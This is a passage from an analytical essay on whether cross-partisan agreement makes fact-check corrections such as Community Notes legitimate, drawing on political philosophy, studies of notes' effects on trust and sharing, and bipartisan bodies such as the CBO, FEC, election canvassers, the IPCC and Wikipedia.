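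If reviewers settled the facts first, approval from each side could be used to judge whether an answer treats the reader's question with respect. People on each side are good judges of that, and readers may be more willing to consider an unwelcome fact when they feel respected. Their approval would no longer be treated as evidence that the facts were correct. Questions of value have fewer facts to settle, so approval could decide more of the answer.

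The line between facts and framing isn't always clear. An answer could open with two paragraphs about the invalid ballots and mention the margin only in its last sentence. It would contain every required fact, but many readers would stop before reaching the most important one. Developers would therefore have to specify where the main finding appears as well as what it says, for example by requiring it in the first sentence.

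## Legitimacy and accuracy as separate goals

Even if a chatbot gives the recount margin in its first sentence, readers may still reject the answer because they think its developers had no right to settle the question. Their objection is about legitimacy. An answer or a body is legitimate when people have reason to accept it even if they dislike the result. Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, use a similar definition from earlier research, in which people see a legitimate institution as the right body to decide even when they think it has decided wrongly. For example, footballers treat a referee as legitimate when they think a call was wrong but play on because the decision is the referee's to make.

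Legitimacy differs from popularity, trust and truth. A court can issue an unpopular ruling without losing its authority. A swindler may have his victims' trust but not deserve it. A fair trial can convict an innocent person, so a legitimate decision can be mistaken.

The word also has a descriptive and a normative sense, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* explains. A body is legitimate in the descriptive sense if people believe it has the right to decide, and in the normative sense if it really has that right. Surveys can measure legitimacy only in the descriptive sense.

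### Four cases

An answer can be accurate or inaccurate, and both sides can accept it or not. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Both sides accept it | Both sides don't accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | A note that a bombing video is two years old | The notes that Pratt gained votes in every Los Angeles update |
| Inaccurate | The belief in 2003 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction | The draft note that dated a current protest video to 2017 |

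With the bombing video, cross-partisan agreement achieves both goals. Readers get a true correction, and those who distrust the platform know that people like them approved it.

Agreement achieves much less with the Los Angeles notes. The platform avoids overruling anyone, which may preserve its standing with people who believe the rumour, but everyone else gets no correction.

In the Iraq case, agreement did harm because the people who would normally have challenged the error endorsed it. A procedure that publishes such an error can keep its legitimacy, as a court can after a wrongful conviction, but only if it is usually reliable and corrects its mistakes. With the protest video, the requirement for cross-partisan agreement stopped a false correction from appearing.

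A publisher can learn from ratings whether both sides accept an answer, but not whether the answer is correct. Ratings also seldom test the publisher's legitimacy, because legitimacy matters most when people dislike a result, and Community Notes mostly publishes notes that both sides like. The system disappoints people whose posts receive corrections and people whose correct notes never appear, and its legitimacy depends largely on whether they have reason to accept these outcomes.

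### Why agreement might make a correction legitimate

A company that attaches a correction to someone's post influences what millions of people believe, and nobody elected it. It can't justify this influence to a critic just by saying the correction is true, because the critic disputes that.

The philosopher John Rawls addressed a similar problem for governments. He thought free people who reason carefully will still disagree about religion and morality because the evidence is complex and they weigh it differently. A government that acts on one group's whole worldview therefore gives everyone else no reason to comply except force. Rawls concluded that officials should justify laws on fundamental questions with reasons that citizens who disagree with them can also reasonably accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* describes the goal as giving members of the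 public sufficient reason to endorse a law or policy.

Rawls's requirement applies to platforms only by analogy. *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* limits it to officials and candidates dealing with fundamental political questions, and says it can seem implausible when applied to the wider culture. A note on a post doesn't force anyone to do anything, so it needs less justification than a law. But a company that corrects posts about elections still has reason to look for grounds that both parties' supporters can accept.

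Rawls's standard also concerns what people could reasonably accept, which may differ from what they do accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* places the standard between consent and truth. The standard would be redundant if it approved only what people already accept, or only what is true. A rating is closer to consent, because a rater can reject a note they have good reason to accept, or approve one for a bad reason. Approval from both sides is therefore evidence, but not proof, that a note rests on acceptable reasons.

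Philosophers disagree about whether the two sides must have the same reasons. Tyndal (2019), in *Public Reason, Non-Public Reasons, and the Accessibility Requirement*, contrasts a consensus model, which requires shared standards, with convergence theories, which let each side rely on its own standards. Suppose a note says that a new jail will cost twice what the mayor claimed. One rater approves because she wants the money spent on schools, and another because he wants lower taxes. Convergence theorists could accept this as agreement, and Community Notes would count both ratings. But neither reason shows that the figure is right. The consensus model is safer for a factual correction, because both raters would have to rely on something they can check, such as the budget.

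David Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008) treats accuracy as part of legitimacy. Deciding a criminal trial by coin flip would treat both sides equally but give nobody a reason to respect the verdict. Estlund argues that a political procedure needs to be acceptable to all qualified points of view and better than chance at reaching correct decisions. It should also be about as accurate as any other acceptable procedure. People then have reason to accept a particular decision even when they think it is wrong, much as they accept a jury's verdict. Estlund's argument is the best philosophical case for cross-partisan agreement, because it explains why a publisher should care about acceptance without claiming that acceptance makes an answer true.

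Whether Community Notes meets Estlund's accuracy condition depends on what counts as a decision. In the earlier example of 200 proposed notes, the platform published 20, of which 18 (90%) were correct, and withheld 102 correct ones. If withholding a note also counts as a decision, the platform decided 96 of the 200 cases correctly (48%), slightly worse than a coin flip. Those 96 are the 18 correct notes it published and the 78 incorrect ones it withheld. A platform with these results could defend its published notes on Estlund's grounds, but it would have to make clear to readers that a missing note is not a verdict.

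The philosopher Fabienne Peter also thinks that legitimacy requires more than citizens' support and depends partly on how decision-makers respond to evidence about what there is most reason to do. She gives the example of an elected government that fails to protect its people from climate change. By the same reasoning, a platform that ignored clear election records because raters were divided would lose some of its legitimacy, even if it followed its own rules.

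### Whose acceptance counts

No standard can require everyone's acceptance, since a single fanatic could then block anything. Rawls writes that his theory doesn't engage people for whom politics is "a relentless struggle to win the world for the whole truth". Only reasonable people's acceptance counts, so someone has to decide who is reasonable. In Los Angeles, a publisher could have reached agreement immediately by leaving out everyone who believed the rumour, but only by assuming that the rumour was false, which is what the note was meant to establish. Philosophers including Joseph Raz and David Enoch have questioned whether any coherent account of reasonable acceptability exists.

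X also has to decide how much influence each rater gets on Community Notes. It gives full weight only to raters whose early ratings usually match the eventual result. After accounting for viewpoint, its core model gives the raters it includes equal influence on a note's estimated quality. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) proposes giving more influence to raters whose judgements, after the same adjustment, closely track the quality estimates, which come from everyone's ratings. On 45 million ratings from before the 2024 American election, this method needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match the current model's accuracy.

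With this method, no one has to decide who is reasonable. But Goyal and colleagues had no independent record of which real notes were good, and they point out that truth labels are hard to assign without drawing criticism from one or both political camps. "Accuracy" in their main test therefore means closeness to an estimate based on more ratings. If nearly everyone shares a mistake, the one rater who notices it will look unreliable.

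One reply to the objection is to judge people's conduct instead of their opinions. On this view, a reasonable rater applies the same standard of evidence whichever side it helps. A woman who accepts a county's records when her candidate wins and rejects them when he loses would fail this test, whatever her party. The test doesn't assume that the rumour is false, but someone who rejects every official count would pass it and could still block the correction.

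Estlund accepts that agreement can't justify every step. He argues that defenders of the standard have to claim that it is true, because otherwise any group could call its own members the reasonable ones and pass its own test. He therefore concedes much of the objection, but every procedure depends on a decision made before it begins, just as someone must decide who can serve on a jury before any jury can reach a verdict.

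A publisher can also count everyone and accept the deadlocks. It then doesn't have to judge who is reasonable, but anyone can help block a correction, and readers who needed it can fairly complain.

Estlund's reply is the most convincing for factual corrections. A publisher that relies on county records should explain how officials make them and how others can check them, rather than claim that they count only because both sides approve of them.

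### What people accept when they disagree

Martel and colleagues tested which decision-makers Americans regard as legitimate. In the summer of 2023, 3,000 people each rated 20 hypothetical panels that would decide whether posts were harmfully misleading. The researchers told participants to suppose they disagreed with a panel's decision, so the ratings measure legitimacy and not just approval. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. Unless noted otherwise, each panel had three members who didn't discuss their decisions.

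| Who decides | Perceived legitimacy |
|---|---|
| Experts on the subject | 4.2 |
| Politically balanced jury of 30, with a knowledge test and discussion | 4.2 |
| Professional fact-checkers | 4.1 |
| Journalists | 3.7 |
| Politically balanced jury | 3.6 |
| Jury of the platform's users | 3.2 |
| Computer algorithm | 3.0 |
| Head of the company | 2.8 |
| Coin flip | 2.8 |

People regarded a company's chief executive as no more legitimate than a coin flip, which supports the worry about companies that decide alone. But even Republicans rated a basic panel of experts above a basic panel of laypeople. They preferred the lay jury only when it was larger, had passed a test of news knowledge and could discuss the posts, and Democrats preferred experts even then.

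Community Notes lacks several features that raised the ratings. Its raters volunteer, take no knowledge test and don't deliberate as a jury, and software combines their judgements. It has far more than three raters, which helps, though a jury of 3,000 did no better than one of 30. The experiment also didn't test a rule under which both sides must agree. Political balance by itself added little. A balanced jury of three scored only 0.17 points higher than a nationally representative one, and when both had all the extra features, the representative jury scored slightly higher.

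### Explanation, source and agreement

People may trust a published note because it explains the error, because ordinary users wrote it, or because people on opposing political sides approved it. To show which of these matters, an experiment has to vary one while holding the others constant.

*Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, by Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs, compares trust in three kinds of fact-check. The researchers showed 1,810 Americans real posts. Some saw misleading posts with a plain flag crediting either experts or the community, and others saw them with a note. On a scale from 0 to 100, average trust was 59 for expert flags, 57 for community flags and 63 for notes. The two flags differed only in the source they named, so crediting the community instead of experts slightly lowered trust.

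A second experiment, with 675 people, added a community flag to the notes. The researchers combined the two experiments and estimated that an explanation raised trust by 5.4 points over the same flag alone. The explanation therefore mattered more than the source. The gain was 6.7 points among Trump supporters, who trusted fact-checks least, and 3.5 points among Biden supporters.

However, people who said they rarely relied on fact-checks, the readers platforms most want to win over, trusted notes no more than expert flags. Notes also didn't improve people's overall ability to tell misleading posts from other posts significantly more than expert flags did.

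The experiment can't show what cross-partisan agreement contributed, because every note in it had passed X's algorithm. It also had no expert-written notes, so it doesn't show whether experts who explained themselves would have earned the same trust.

Vu and Saling (2026), in *Trust the crowd*, compared crowd and expert explanations by showing 102 people false claims about homelessness, followed by either an imitation community note or an imitation Reuters fact-check. Average belief in the claims fell by 7.6 points out of 100 with the notes and by 6.2 with the fact-checks, and the difference was not significant. The title calls crowdsourced checks "as effective" as expert ones, but the sample is too small to establish that. The published statistics are consistent with notes doing about 7 points better or about 4 points worse. The two formats also looked different, so even a clear result would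 not have shown the effect of the source alone.

Explanations don't always help. *Does Explanation Matter?* (2023) found that people rated false headlines about COVID-19 as more accurate when a warning came with an explanation than when it appeared alone, though the difference was barely statistically significant. One possible reason for the higher ratings is that some explanations give readers something to argue with.

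Twitter's 2021 survey comes closest to testing the agreement procedure. Notes chosen by the bridging algorithm reduced agreement with misleading tweets more than notes chosen by a supermajority did. But the two sets of notes differed, so the bridging notes may have worked better because they were clearer or more accurate.

Agreement could increase trust in two ways, and each needs its own test. Requiring agreement could select notes with wording that both sides can tolerate. To test this, researchers could compare readers' trust in notes that passed the rule with their trust in equally accurate notes that failed it, without telling them which were which. Knowing about the agreement could also reassure readers. To test that, researchers could show everyone the same note and tell a random half that people who usually disagree had approved it. If telling them made no difference to their trust,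 a publisher could get the same trust from a well-written note without waiting for agreement.

### Sharing and deletion after a note appears

Studies of behaviour on X suggest that published notes influence users on both the left and the right. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026) compared posts that received a public note with similar posts whose proposed notes were never published. Notes reduced later reposts by 61.2%. The reduction was almost identical among left-leaning and right-leaning users, though it was smaller for political posts and among people who had previously interacted with the post's author. X's recommendation algorithm doesn't penalise posts with notes, so the researchers attribute the drop to users' choices.

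Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, instead compared each of 6,757 posts with notes to an artificial match, which they built by combining posts without notes to reproduce the same early history. They found that after a note appeared, posts received 46.1% fewer reposts than their matches, but only 13.5% fewer new views.

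Both studies found a much smaller effect on a post's total spread, because most notes arrive late. Total reposts fell by 14.9% in the first study and 11.6% in the second.

Notes also lead people to delete posts. Chuai and colleagues compared posts whose notes scored just above X's threshold of 0.40 with those whose notes scored just below it, and found that a public note raised the odds of deletion by 94.3%. If 15% of the posts would have been deleted without a public note, that increase would bring the share to about 26%.

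Notes just above and just below 0.40 have almost the same support, so comparing them gives good evidence about the effect of displaying a note but can't show how much the support itself adds to that effect. Notes with higher scores did reduce sharing more, but they may also have been better written.

If people share a post less after a note is added, that doesn't prove they trust the note. Some may still believe the post but be embarrassed to share it with a correction attached. *Community Fact-Checks Trigger Moral Outrage in Replies to Misleading Posts* (2024) found that notes increase moral outrage in the replies, which can happen even when a note reduces the post's spread.

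### Distrusted corrections and withheld ones

A publisher with an accurate correction that one side rejects can show it and have many readers dismiss it, or withhold it and inform nobody. Platforms that wait for both sides to agree would rather leave readers uninformed than show a correction that many of them would dismiss.

The timing results suggest that waiting for cross-partisan agreement often prevents fewer reposts than publishing a less trusted correction early. Chuai and colleagues estimate that the notes in their study would have cut total reposts by 52.3% instead of 14.9% if they had all appeared two hours after the posts. If distrust reduces a correction's effect by the same percentage whenever it appears, corrections published at two hours could lose about 70% of their effect and still prevent as many reposts as the current notes do. This assumes that someone can write an accurate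 correction within two hours, and that a contested post spreads like the posts in the study.

The main argument for withholding correct but contested notes is that a distrusted note may make the others less effective. Suppose a platform publishes 20 agreed notes that each prevent 600 reposts, or 12,000 in total. It could also publish 80 correct but contested notes that each prevent 50, or 4,000 in total. Adding them is worthwhile unless the distrust they cause reduces the effect of the agreed notes by more than a third.

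The size of this spillover may decide the question, but the studies of trust and sharing don't measure it. Martel and colleagues suggest studying how people's views of a panel change as they see more of its decisions. A platform could show contested notes to a random group of users for several months, then check whether those users respond less to notes that both sides approved.

A publisher also needs to know how often its corrections are right without the agreement check, how many of a post's views are still to come, and how much distrust reduces a correction's effect. It should publish a correction before there is agreement, even if people will distrust it, when anyone can check the evidence and delay would cause harm that a later note couldn't undo. It should wait for agreement when the evidence is incomplete, the dispute is mostly about emphasis or values, or its early corrections are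 often wrong.

Suppose a post on election day says that polls close at five when they close at eight. The publisher should link to the official hours at once, even if half of the post's readers distrust election officials. If a post instead says that the mayor has abandoned the city's workers, leaving it without a note does little harm, and a note that only the mayor's supporters accept probably wouldn't persuade anyone else.

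## Institutions built to be believed by both parties

A publisher that links to official polling hours relies on a public body that both parties have some reason to believe. Congress, state legislatures, climate scientists and encyclopedia editors have tried to build bodies like that. These bodies differ in who picks the members, what counts as a decision, what happens when members split, and how outsiders can check the result.

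| Body | Who picks the members | What counts as a decision | If members split | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office | Leaders of the House and Senate pick a director | A published estimate | Nobody votes | Actual budget totals |
| Wayne County canvassers, Michigan | County commissioners, from party nominees | At least three votes of four | The state board takes over | Recounts and audits |
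| Federal Election Commission | The president, with Senate approval | Four votes of six | No action | Courts, within narrow limits |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Its scientific leaders, from nominees | No government objects to a line | Delegates reword or drop the line | The full scientific report |
| Wikipedia | Anyone can edit | Rough consensus among editors | The earlier text usually stays | Cited sources |
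| Adversarial collaboration | The rival researchers | The result of an agreed test | Each side publishes its own reading | New data |

### The Congressional Budget Office

Congress created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in 1974 to project the federal budget and estimate what proposed laws would cost. The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate appoint its director for a four-year term, and must by law ignore party when they choose. CBO has no seats reserved for Democrats or Republicans, so when someone calls an estimate biased, it cites its methods and record rather than a balanced membership.

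Some of those methods settle partisan arguments in advance. CBO (2025) explains that its forecasts assume current laws will remain in force, including any changes already scheduled in them. If a tax deduction shrinks after 2029 under current law, the forecast includes the smaller deduction, even if everyone expects Congress to change the law. CBO also has a long-standing agreement with the House and Senate budget committees to leave out a change in administration policy until the administration has taken clear, official and public action. Its analysts therefore don't have to judge whether a president will keep a promise.

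The agreement makes the forecasts less accurate when a president does act. CBO (2026) compared its projections for fiscal 2025 with the actual totals. It had expected $76 billion in customs duties, but the government collected $195 billion, mostly because of tariffs that President Trump imposed after CBO finished its projections. Total revenue was 6% higher than CBO had projected in June 2024, which is about its average miss since 1983. Spending was 2% higher than projected. The two errors partly cancelled out, so the projected deficit was too large by $214 billion, or 0.7% of GDP, compared with an average miss of 1.1%. CBO publishes the data behind these comparisons, so a critic can redo them.

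An older review, CBO (2015), found that CBO's economic forecasts had been about as accurate as the administration's and an average of private forecasts. Two-year forecasts of economic growth typically missed by 1.4 percentage points a year. An independent office may matter more when a president's economists estimate the cost of a law he has signed. Trump's economists put the ten-year cost of the 2025 tax law at $1.8 trillion after counting its effects on the economy, according to CRFB's *Trump CEA Projections Tracker*. CBO's figure was $4.2 trillion, and other estimates ranged from $3.5 trillion to $4.0 trillion. The outside estimates support CBO's, though forecasters who use similar models can share a mistake.

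Critics often use CBO's record against it. RealClearMarkets' *Congress Should Be Skeptical About CBO Projections* (2026), an opinion piece, cites the 6% average error and argues that CBO habitually underestimates revenue, which discourages tax cuts. But the 6% figure ignores the direction of each miss, so it can't show whether the errors tend to go one way. To measure this, CBO (2023) reports a separate average for its economic forecasts in which misses in opposite directions cancel out.

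In *Scoring the Scorekeepers*, Open the Books accuses CBO of favouring Democrats' laws but concedes that its routine forecasts are reasonably accurate. One example it gives is the Affordable Care Act, which CBO first estimated would cost $788 billion over 2010–2019 and later $1.76 trillion over 2012–2022. Those periods aren't comparable because the law's main coverage provisions began in 2014, so the earlier estimate includes six years of them and the later one nine.

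The 2022 law on drug prices is a better example for the critics. CBO originally estimated that the law's Medicare drug provisions would save $129 billion. In July 2026 three Republican committee chairmen said a new CBO letter confirmed that the provisions had raised costs, according to EIN Presswire's *Chairmen Arrington, Guthrie, and Smith, React After CBO Confirms Democrats’ Drug Pricing* (2026). In the same statement, they criticized CBO's original estimate while relying on its new one.

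Democrats complain about CBO too. In 2021 Senator Bernie Sanders objected to its finding that a $15 minimum wage would increase the deficit. Yet both parties keep quoting CBO's numbers, which is better evidence of its accuracy than attacks from both parties, since a careless forecaster would also attract those. Each party could find something to cite in CBO's February 2026 estimates that the Republican tax law would add $4.7 trillion to deficits over ten years and that Trump's tariffs would reduce them by $3 trillion (The Spokesman-Review, *GOP tax law fuels steeper deficits partly buffered by Trump's tariff revenue*, 2026).

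Budget totals are a weaker check on the estimate for a single law. Nobody can observe what Medicare would have cost without the 2022 law, and a bill that fails has no result to compare with its estimate.

### Election boards and the duty to certify

Wayne County, which includes Detroit, has a Board of Canvassers made up of two Democrats and two Republicans. After an election the board checks the paperwork and certifies the totals. On 17 November 2020 its two Republicans voted against certifying the presidential election, and the board deadlocked. They objected that in many Detroit precincts the number of ballots didn't match the number of voters recorded.

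The mismatches were real but involved a few hundred votes. Joe Biden had won the county by more than 330,000 votes and the state by about 154,000. After hours of angry public comment, the two Republicans changed their votes, and the board certified the results unanimously and asked for an audit. The next day both signed statements trying to withdraw their votes. State officials replied that they could not legally do so.

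Holding out would have done more to delay the result than to change it. Michigan law gave the county board 14 days after the election to finish. If it failed, the job passed to a state board, which also had two members from each party, and a court could order officials to carry out their duty. On 23 November the state board certified the statewide result by three votes to none, with one abstention. Aaron Van Langevelde, the Republican who voted yes, said that the law required the board to certify and gave it no authority to investigate fraud.

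The duty to certify limited the partisan veto because canvassers had to decide only whether the counties' returns were complete and added up. People who suspected fraud could ask for a recount, an audit or a court hearing. These checks are necessary because a board that must certify could approve a total that later turns out to be wrong. In this case they supported the count. A Republican-led committee of the state senate reported in 2021 that it had found no evidence of widespread fraud.

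The system still depended heavily on Van Langevelde. If he had abstained too, a court would probably have ordered certification, but federal deadlines were only weeks away. In 2022 Michigan voters amended the state constitution to say explicitly that canvassers have no discretion to refuse.

At the federal level, the Election Assistance Commission, which certifies voting systems and advises local officials, has lost all its members. No more than two of its four commissioners may belong to one party. In July 2026 Trump dismissed its two Democrats, and its last Republican resigned, according to NHPR's *President Trump cleans house at the bipartisan Election Assistance Commission* (2026). The Senate had confirmed all three unanimously. A White House official cited a Supreme Court decision from the previous month that gave presidents more freedom to remove members of independent agencies. Balancing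 the parties on a board offers little protection if the leader of one party can dismiss its members.

### The Federal Election Commission

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces the law on money in federal campaigns. No more than three of its six members may come from one party, and it needs four votes to open an investigation, issue formal advice or make a rule. Congress designed it this way to prevent partisan enforcement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Deadlocked Votes Among Members of the Federal Election Commission* (2009). Three members from one party therefore can't use the agency against their opponents on their own, but they can block action against their allies.

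How often this happens depends on what counts as a deadlock. In *Supplemental Responses*, Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor, then the FEC's three Republican members, discuss 451 closed enforcement cases that commissioners had considered in private meetings since 2019. In 64% of them, there was at least one vote in which no position won the support of four commissioners. In 14%, this happened on every vote except the one to close the file. They argue that even the lower figure exaggerates the problem, because it omits 168 easier cases that commissioners had settled in a single written vote. Including those lowers it to about 10%.

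In *Supplementary Responses* (2019), Ellen Weintraub, then the commission's Democratic chair, gave a similar figure for an earlier period, 16%, but drew the opposite conclusion. She wrote that agreeing to dismiss complaints against people who had broken no law was "hardly noteworthy". She thought the test was whether commissioners could agree to act against people who had broken the law. The Brennan Center, which favours tighter campaign finance rules, found that deadlocks had also become more common when candidates asked for advice. Before 2008, the commission failed to answer at least one question in 4.9% of requests a year. That rose to 24.1% a year from 2008 to 2018.

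These figures can't show which side was right. Democrats usually wanted to follow the staff lawyers' recommendation to proceed, and Republicans could reply that the lawyers recommended it too readily. An investigation might have produced evidence that settled some of these disputes, but opening one also required four votes, which a split commission didn't have.

Court decisions made the deadlocks more powerful, eventually letting three of the six commissioners end a case almost as securely as a majority could. Moore (2025), in *The Positive Power of Three at the FEC*, explains that in 1992 judges reviewing a dismissal began to defer to the reasons of the three commissioners who had blocked the case. In 2018 an appeals court ruled that judges couldn't review the dismissal if those commissioners cited their discretion over which cases to pursue.

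Democratic commissioners responded between 2018 and 2022 by withholding the votes the FEC needed to dismiss complaints (a majority) and to defend itself in court (four). Complaints stayed open, and the agency went undefended when the people who had filed them sued over the delay. If a judge ordered the FEC to act and it missed the deadline, those people could sue the alleged violator directly. Tom Moore, who helped develop this strategy as Weintraub's counsel, is an advocate for it, but his account shows that three votes can either end a case or send it to court, depending on what the law requires when the commission lacks the votes to act.

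An end to deadlock doesn't guarantee better decisions either. In 2024 one Democrat began voting with the three Republicans to loosen limits on fundraising and spending, according to AllSides' *How the Federal Election Commission Went From Deadlock to Deregulation* (2024). The decisions had support from both parties only because that one member crossed over. A four-vote rule measures agreement among six officials, which can differ greatly from agreement between the parties' supporters.

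The commission now has too few members to enforce campaign finance law. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026) reports that Sean Cooksey resigned in January 2025, Trump removed Weintraub weeks later, and Allen Dickerson's resignation that spring left three members, one short of a quorum. Trey Trainor left in October. Since May 2025 the FEC hasn't been able to open an investigation, impose a fine or issue formal advice, and its backlog of cases grew in a year from 154 to 307. When a Republican and a Democratic congressman asked for help in keeping AI chatbots from giving voters false information about the midterms, a commissioner replied that the agency couldn't act.

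On 2 December 2026, the Federal Election Commission's only two members were Democrats. *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that a Senate committee had advanced two Republican nominees on a party-line vote the day before. If the Senate confirms them, the commission will have the four members it needs for a quorum. But an investigation will still legally require four votes, so any one commissioner could block it.

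Limiting how many seats one party can hold doesn't guarantee any to the other party. Senator Ted Cruz made this point in a similar dispute about the Federal Communications Commission. When Democrats objected to Republican nominees without Democratic ones, he said that nothing requires a president to nominate in pairs, according to TV Technology's *Senate Commerce Committee Approves Thumann Severs for FCC Commissioner*.

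### Climate summaries that governments approve line by line

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) asks volunteer scientists to assess published research on climate change. The full reports run to thousands of pages, so most officials read only the summary for policymakers. The scientists draft it, and delegates from member governments then meet with them to review it line by line until no government objects.

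The scientists also have a veto. They must confirm that every change to the summary is consistent with the full report, which governments accept as a whole without rewriting. A government can therefore keep a finding out of the summary, but it can't insert one that the scientists reject.

Approval sometimes removes important material. In 2014 governments cut figures that grouped countries by income from the summary on reducing emissions, because the groupings could influence later negotiations over who should pay. Robert Stavins, who had led a chapter on international cooperation, complained that the summary for policymakers had become a summary "by" policymakers. The evidence remained in the full report, where far fewer people would see it.

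*A Multistage Crucible of Revision and Approval Shapes IPCC Policymaker Summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) systematically examined the revisions and found that government review and approval generally made the summaries longer. This doesn't fit the idea that governments mainly delete things. But added text can make a finding more precise or obscure it with qualifications, so the extra length doesn't show whether approval weakens the wording. Some of the researchers had held senior roles in the IPCC's work.

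The approval process has still allowed strong statements about the central question. In 2021 the delegates, including those of major oil exporters, approved a summary that called human influence on warming unequivocal. Their acceptance resembles testimony against interest and makes it harder for the same governments to dispute the finding in climate negotiations. But it adds little evidence that the finding is true, because the delegates were responding to the scientists' assessment and hadn't studied the climate independently.

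Governments have found it harder to agree on the panel's own schedule, and during 2025 they repeatedly failed to set a timetable for the next set of reports. In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the panel. Agreement may be easier without a reluctant government, but it also means less, because one of the most likely objectors no longer has to accept the text.

### Wikipedia's rule about sources

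Wikipedia's neutrality policy requires editors to represent the significant views in published reliable sources, in proportion to their prominence in those sources. A view's popularity among editors or the public doesn't matter. Stray borrowed from this policy but based the standard on approval instead of sources. In the Los Angeles case, Wikipedia's editors would follow the county's records and the news reports that checked them, whether or not people who believed the rumour approved.

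Wikipedia editors who disagree are supposed to argue from sources and policy until they reach a rough consensus, and an uninvolved editor can judge the outcome of a long dispute. If there is no consensus, the earlier version usually stays, but the default depends partly on which mistake would be worse. Editors usually remove contested claims about living people, for example, because a false accusation can do serious harm.

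In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (2019), Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues found that Wikipedia articles edited by politically mixed groups tended to be of higher quality than those edited by like-minded ones. They measured quality on Wikipedia's own scale, so this isn't an independent test of accuracy. Greenstein and Zhu (2018) compared nearly 4,000 pairs of articles on American politics from Wikipedia and *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Wikipedia's articles used more of the phrases that Democrats favour in Congress, although the difference was smaller in heavily revised articles. Such phrases can still be accurate, but a Republican reader might reasonably notice the slant.

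Disputes about neutrality become disputes about which sources to use. Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, argued in 2025 that its list of unreliable sources rules out too many conservative outlets, and proposed allowing competing articles on the same subject. A biased list can lead to biased articles even when editors follow the policy perfectly. But if the list is sound, competing articles would give readers a choice between a well-supported account and a poor one.

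Later that year the other founder, Jimmy Wales, objected to the article on genocide in Gaza because it stated in Wikipedia's own voice that Israel was committing genocide. He wanted the opening to attribute the claim to those who made it. Editors who defended the wording cited the weight of scholarly opinion. Both sides appealed to the same policy but disagreed about whether the sources had settled the question.

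### Rivals who agree on a test

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together and write down, before they see any data, which results would count against each of them. They can still disagree about the answer, but they have to agree on what would be a fair test before either side knows whose view the results will contradict.

*Adversarial Testing of Global Neuronal Workspace and Integrated Information Theories of Consciousness* (Cogitate Consortium, 2025) tested two theories of consciousness this way. Supporters of each theory approved the predictions, and laboratories committed to neither ran the experiments, recording brain activity in 256 people as they looked at images.

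Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as a person saw an image, but the researchers didn't find this lasting synchronisation. Global workspace theory predicted a burst of activity involving the front of the brain when an image appeared and another when it disappeared, but the second burst was mostly missing. Some other predictions of each theory succeeded, so the study challenged both theories without ruling out either.

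Leading supporters did not abandon their theories. They could blame a failed prediction on the limits of the measurements or on a detail that wasn't essential. But they couldn't easily say that opponents had rigged the test, and other scientists could compare the published predictions with the results. The method can therefore give outsiders useful evidence even when the rivals never agree. The consortium needed years, however, so the method would be too slow for a rumour spreading today.

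### Why some bodies stall

An agreement on method is most useful when it leaves little to decide later. The CBO and the consciousness researchers settled their methods before they knew whom the results would hurt. Congress agreed to ignore presidential promises whichever party held the presidency, so neither party could expect always to benefit. FEC commissioners also have written rules, but they vote on how to apply them after they know which candidate or group is accused.

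These institutions also work better when someone can check their work against a record they don't control. Treasury totals reveal CBO's errors within a few years, and a recount can expose a bad certification. Readers can compare Wikipedia articles and climate summaries with their sources, but this shows only whether the text represents those sources accurately. If the FEC never investigates a case, there may be no record at all.

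The rule for tied votes affects whether members bargain. If a 3–3 vote gives one side what it wants, that side has no reason to compromise. Suppose three commissioners want a complaint dropped but would accept a small fine as second best. They will vote no if a deadlock ends the case, but they may settle for the small fine if a deadlock sends the case to a judge who might impose a large one. A deadlock among Community Notes raters works like one at the FEC, since the post stays uncorrected and raters who wanted no note have nothing to gain by conceding.

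Not every body should act when its members are divided. Dropping a weak accusation protects an innocent candidate, but refusing to certify an election leaves the public without a result. A duty to add up votes is also easier to write into law than a duty to find the right person guilty, so the FEC couldn't simply copy Michigan.

In 2025 and 2026, the FEC and the Election Assistance Commission showed a different weakness: they stopped working when their members left, rather than when they disagreed. A default that takes effect without a vote can help here too. Under the Michigan law of 2020, the state board would have taken over an unfinished county canvass whether the county's members had split or failed to turn up. At the FEC, unresolved cases stay in the backlog, and nearly a third of them are approaching the five-year limit for enforcement.
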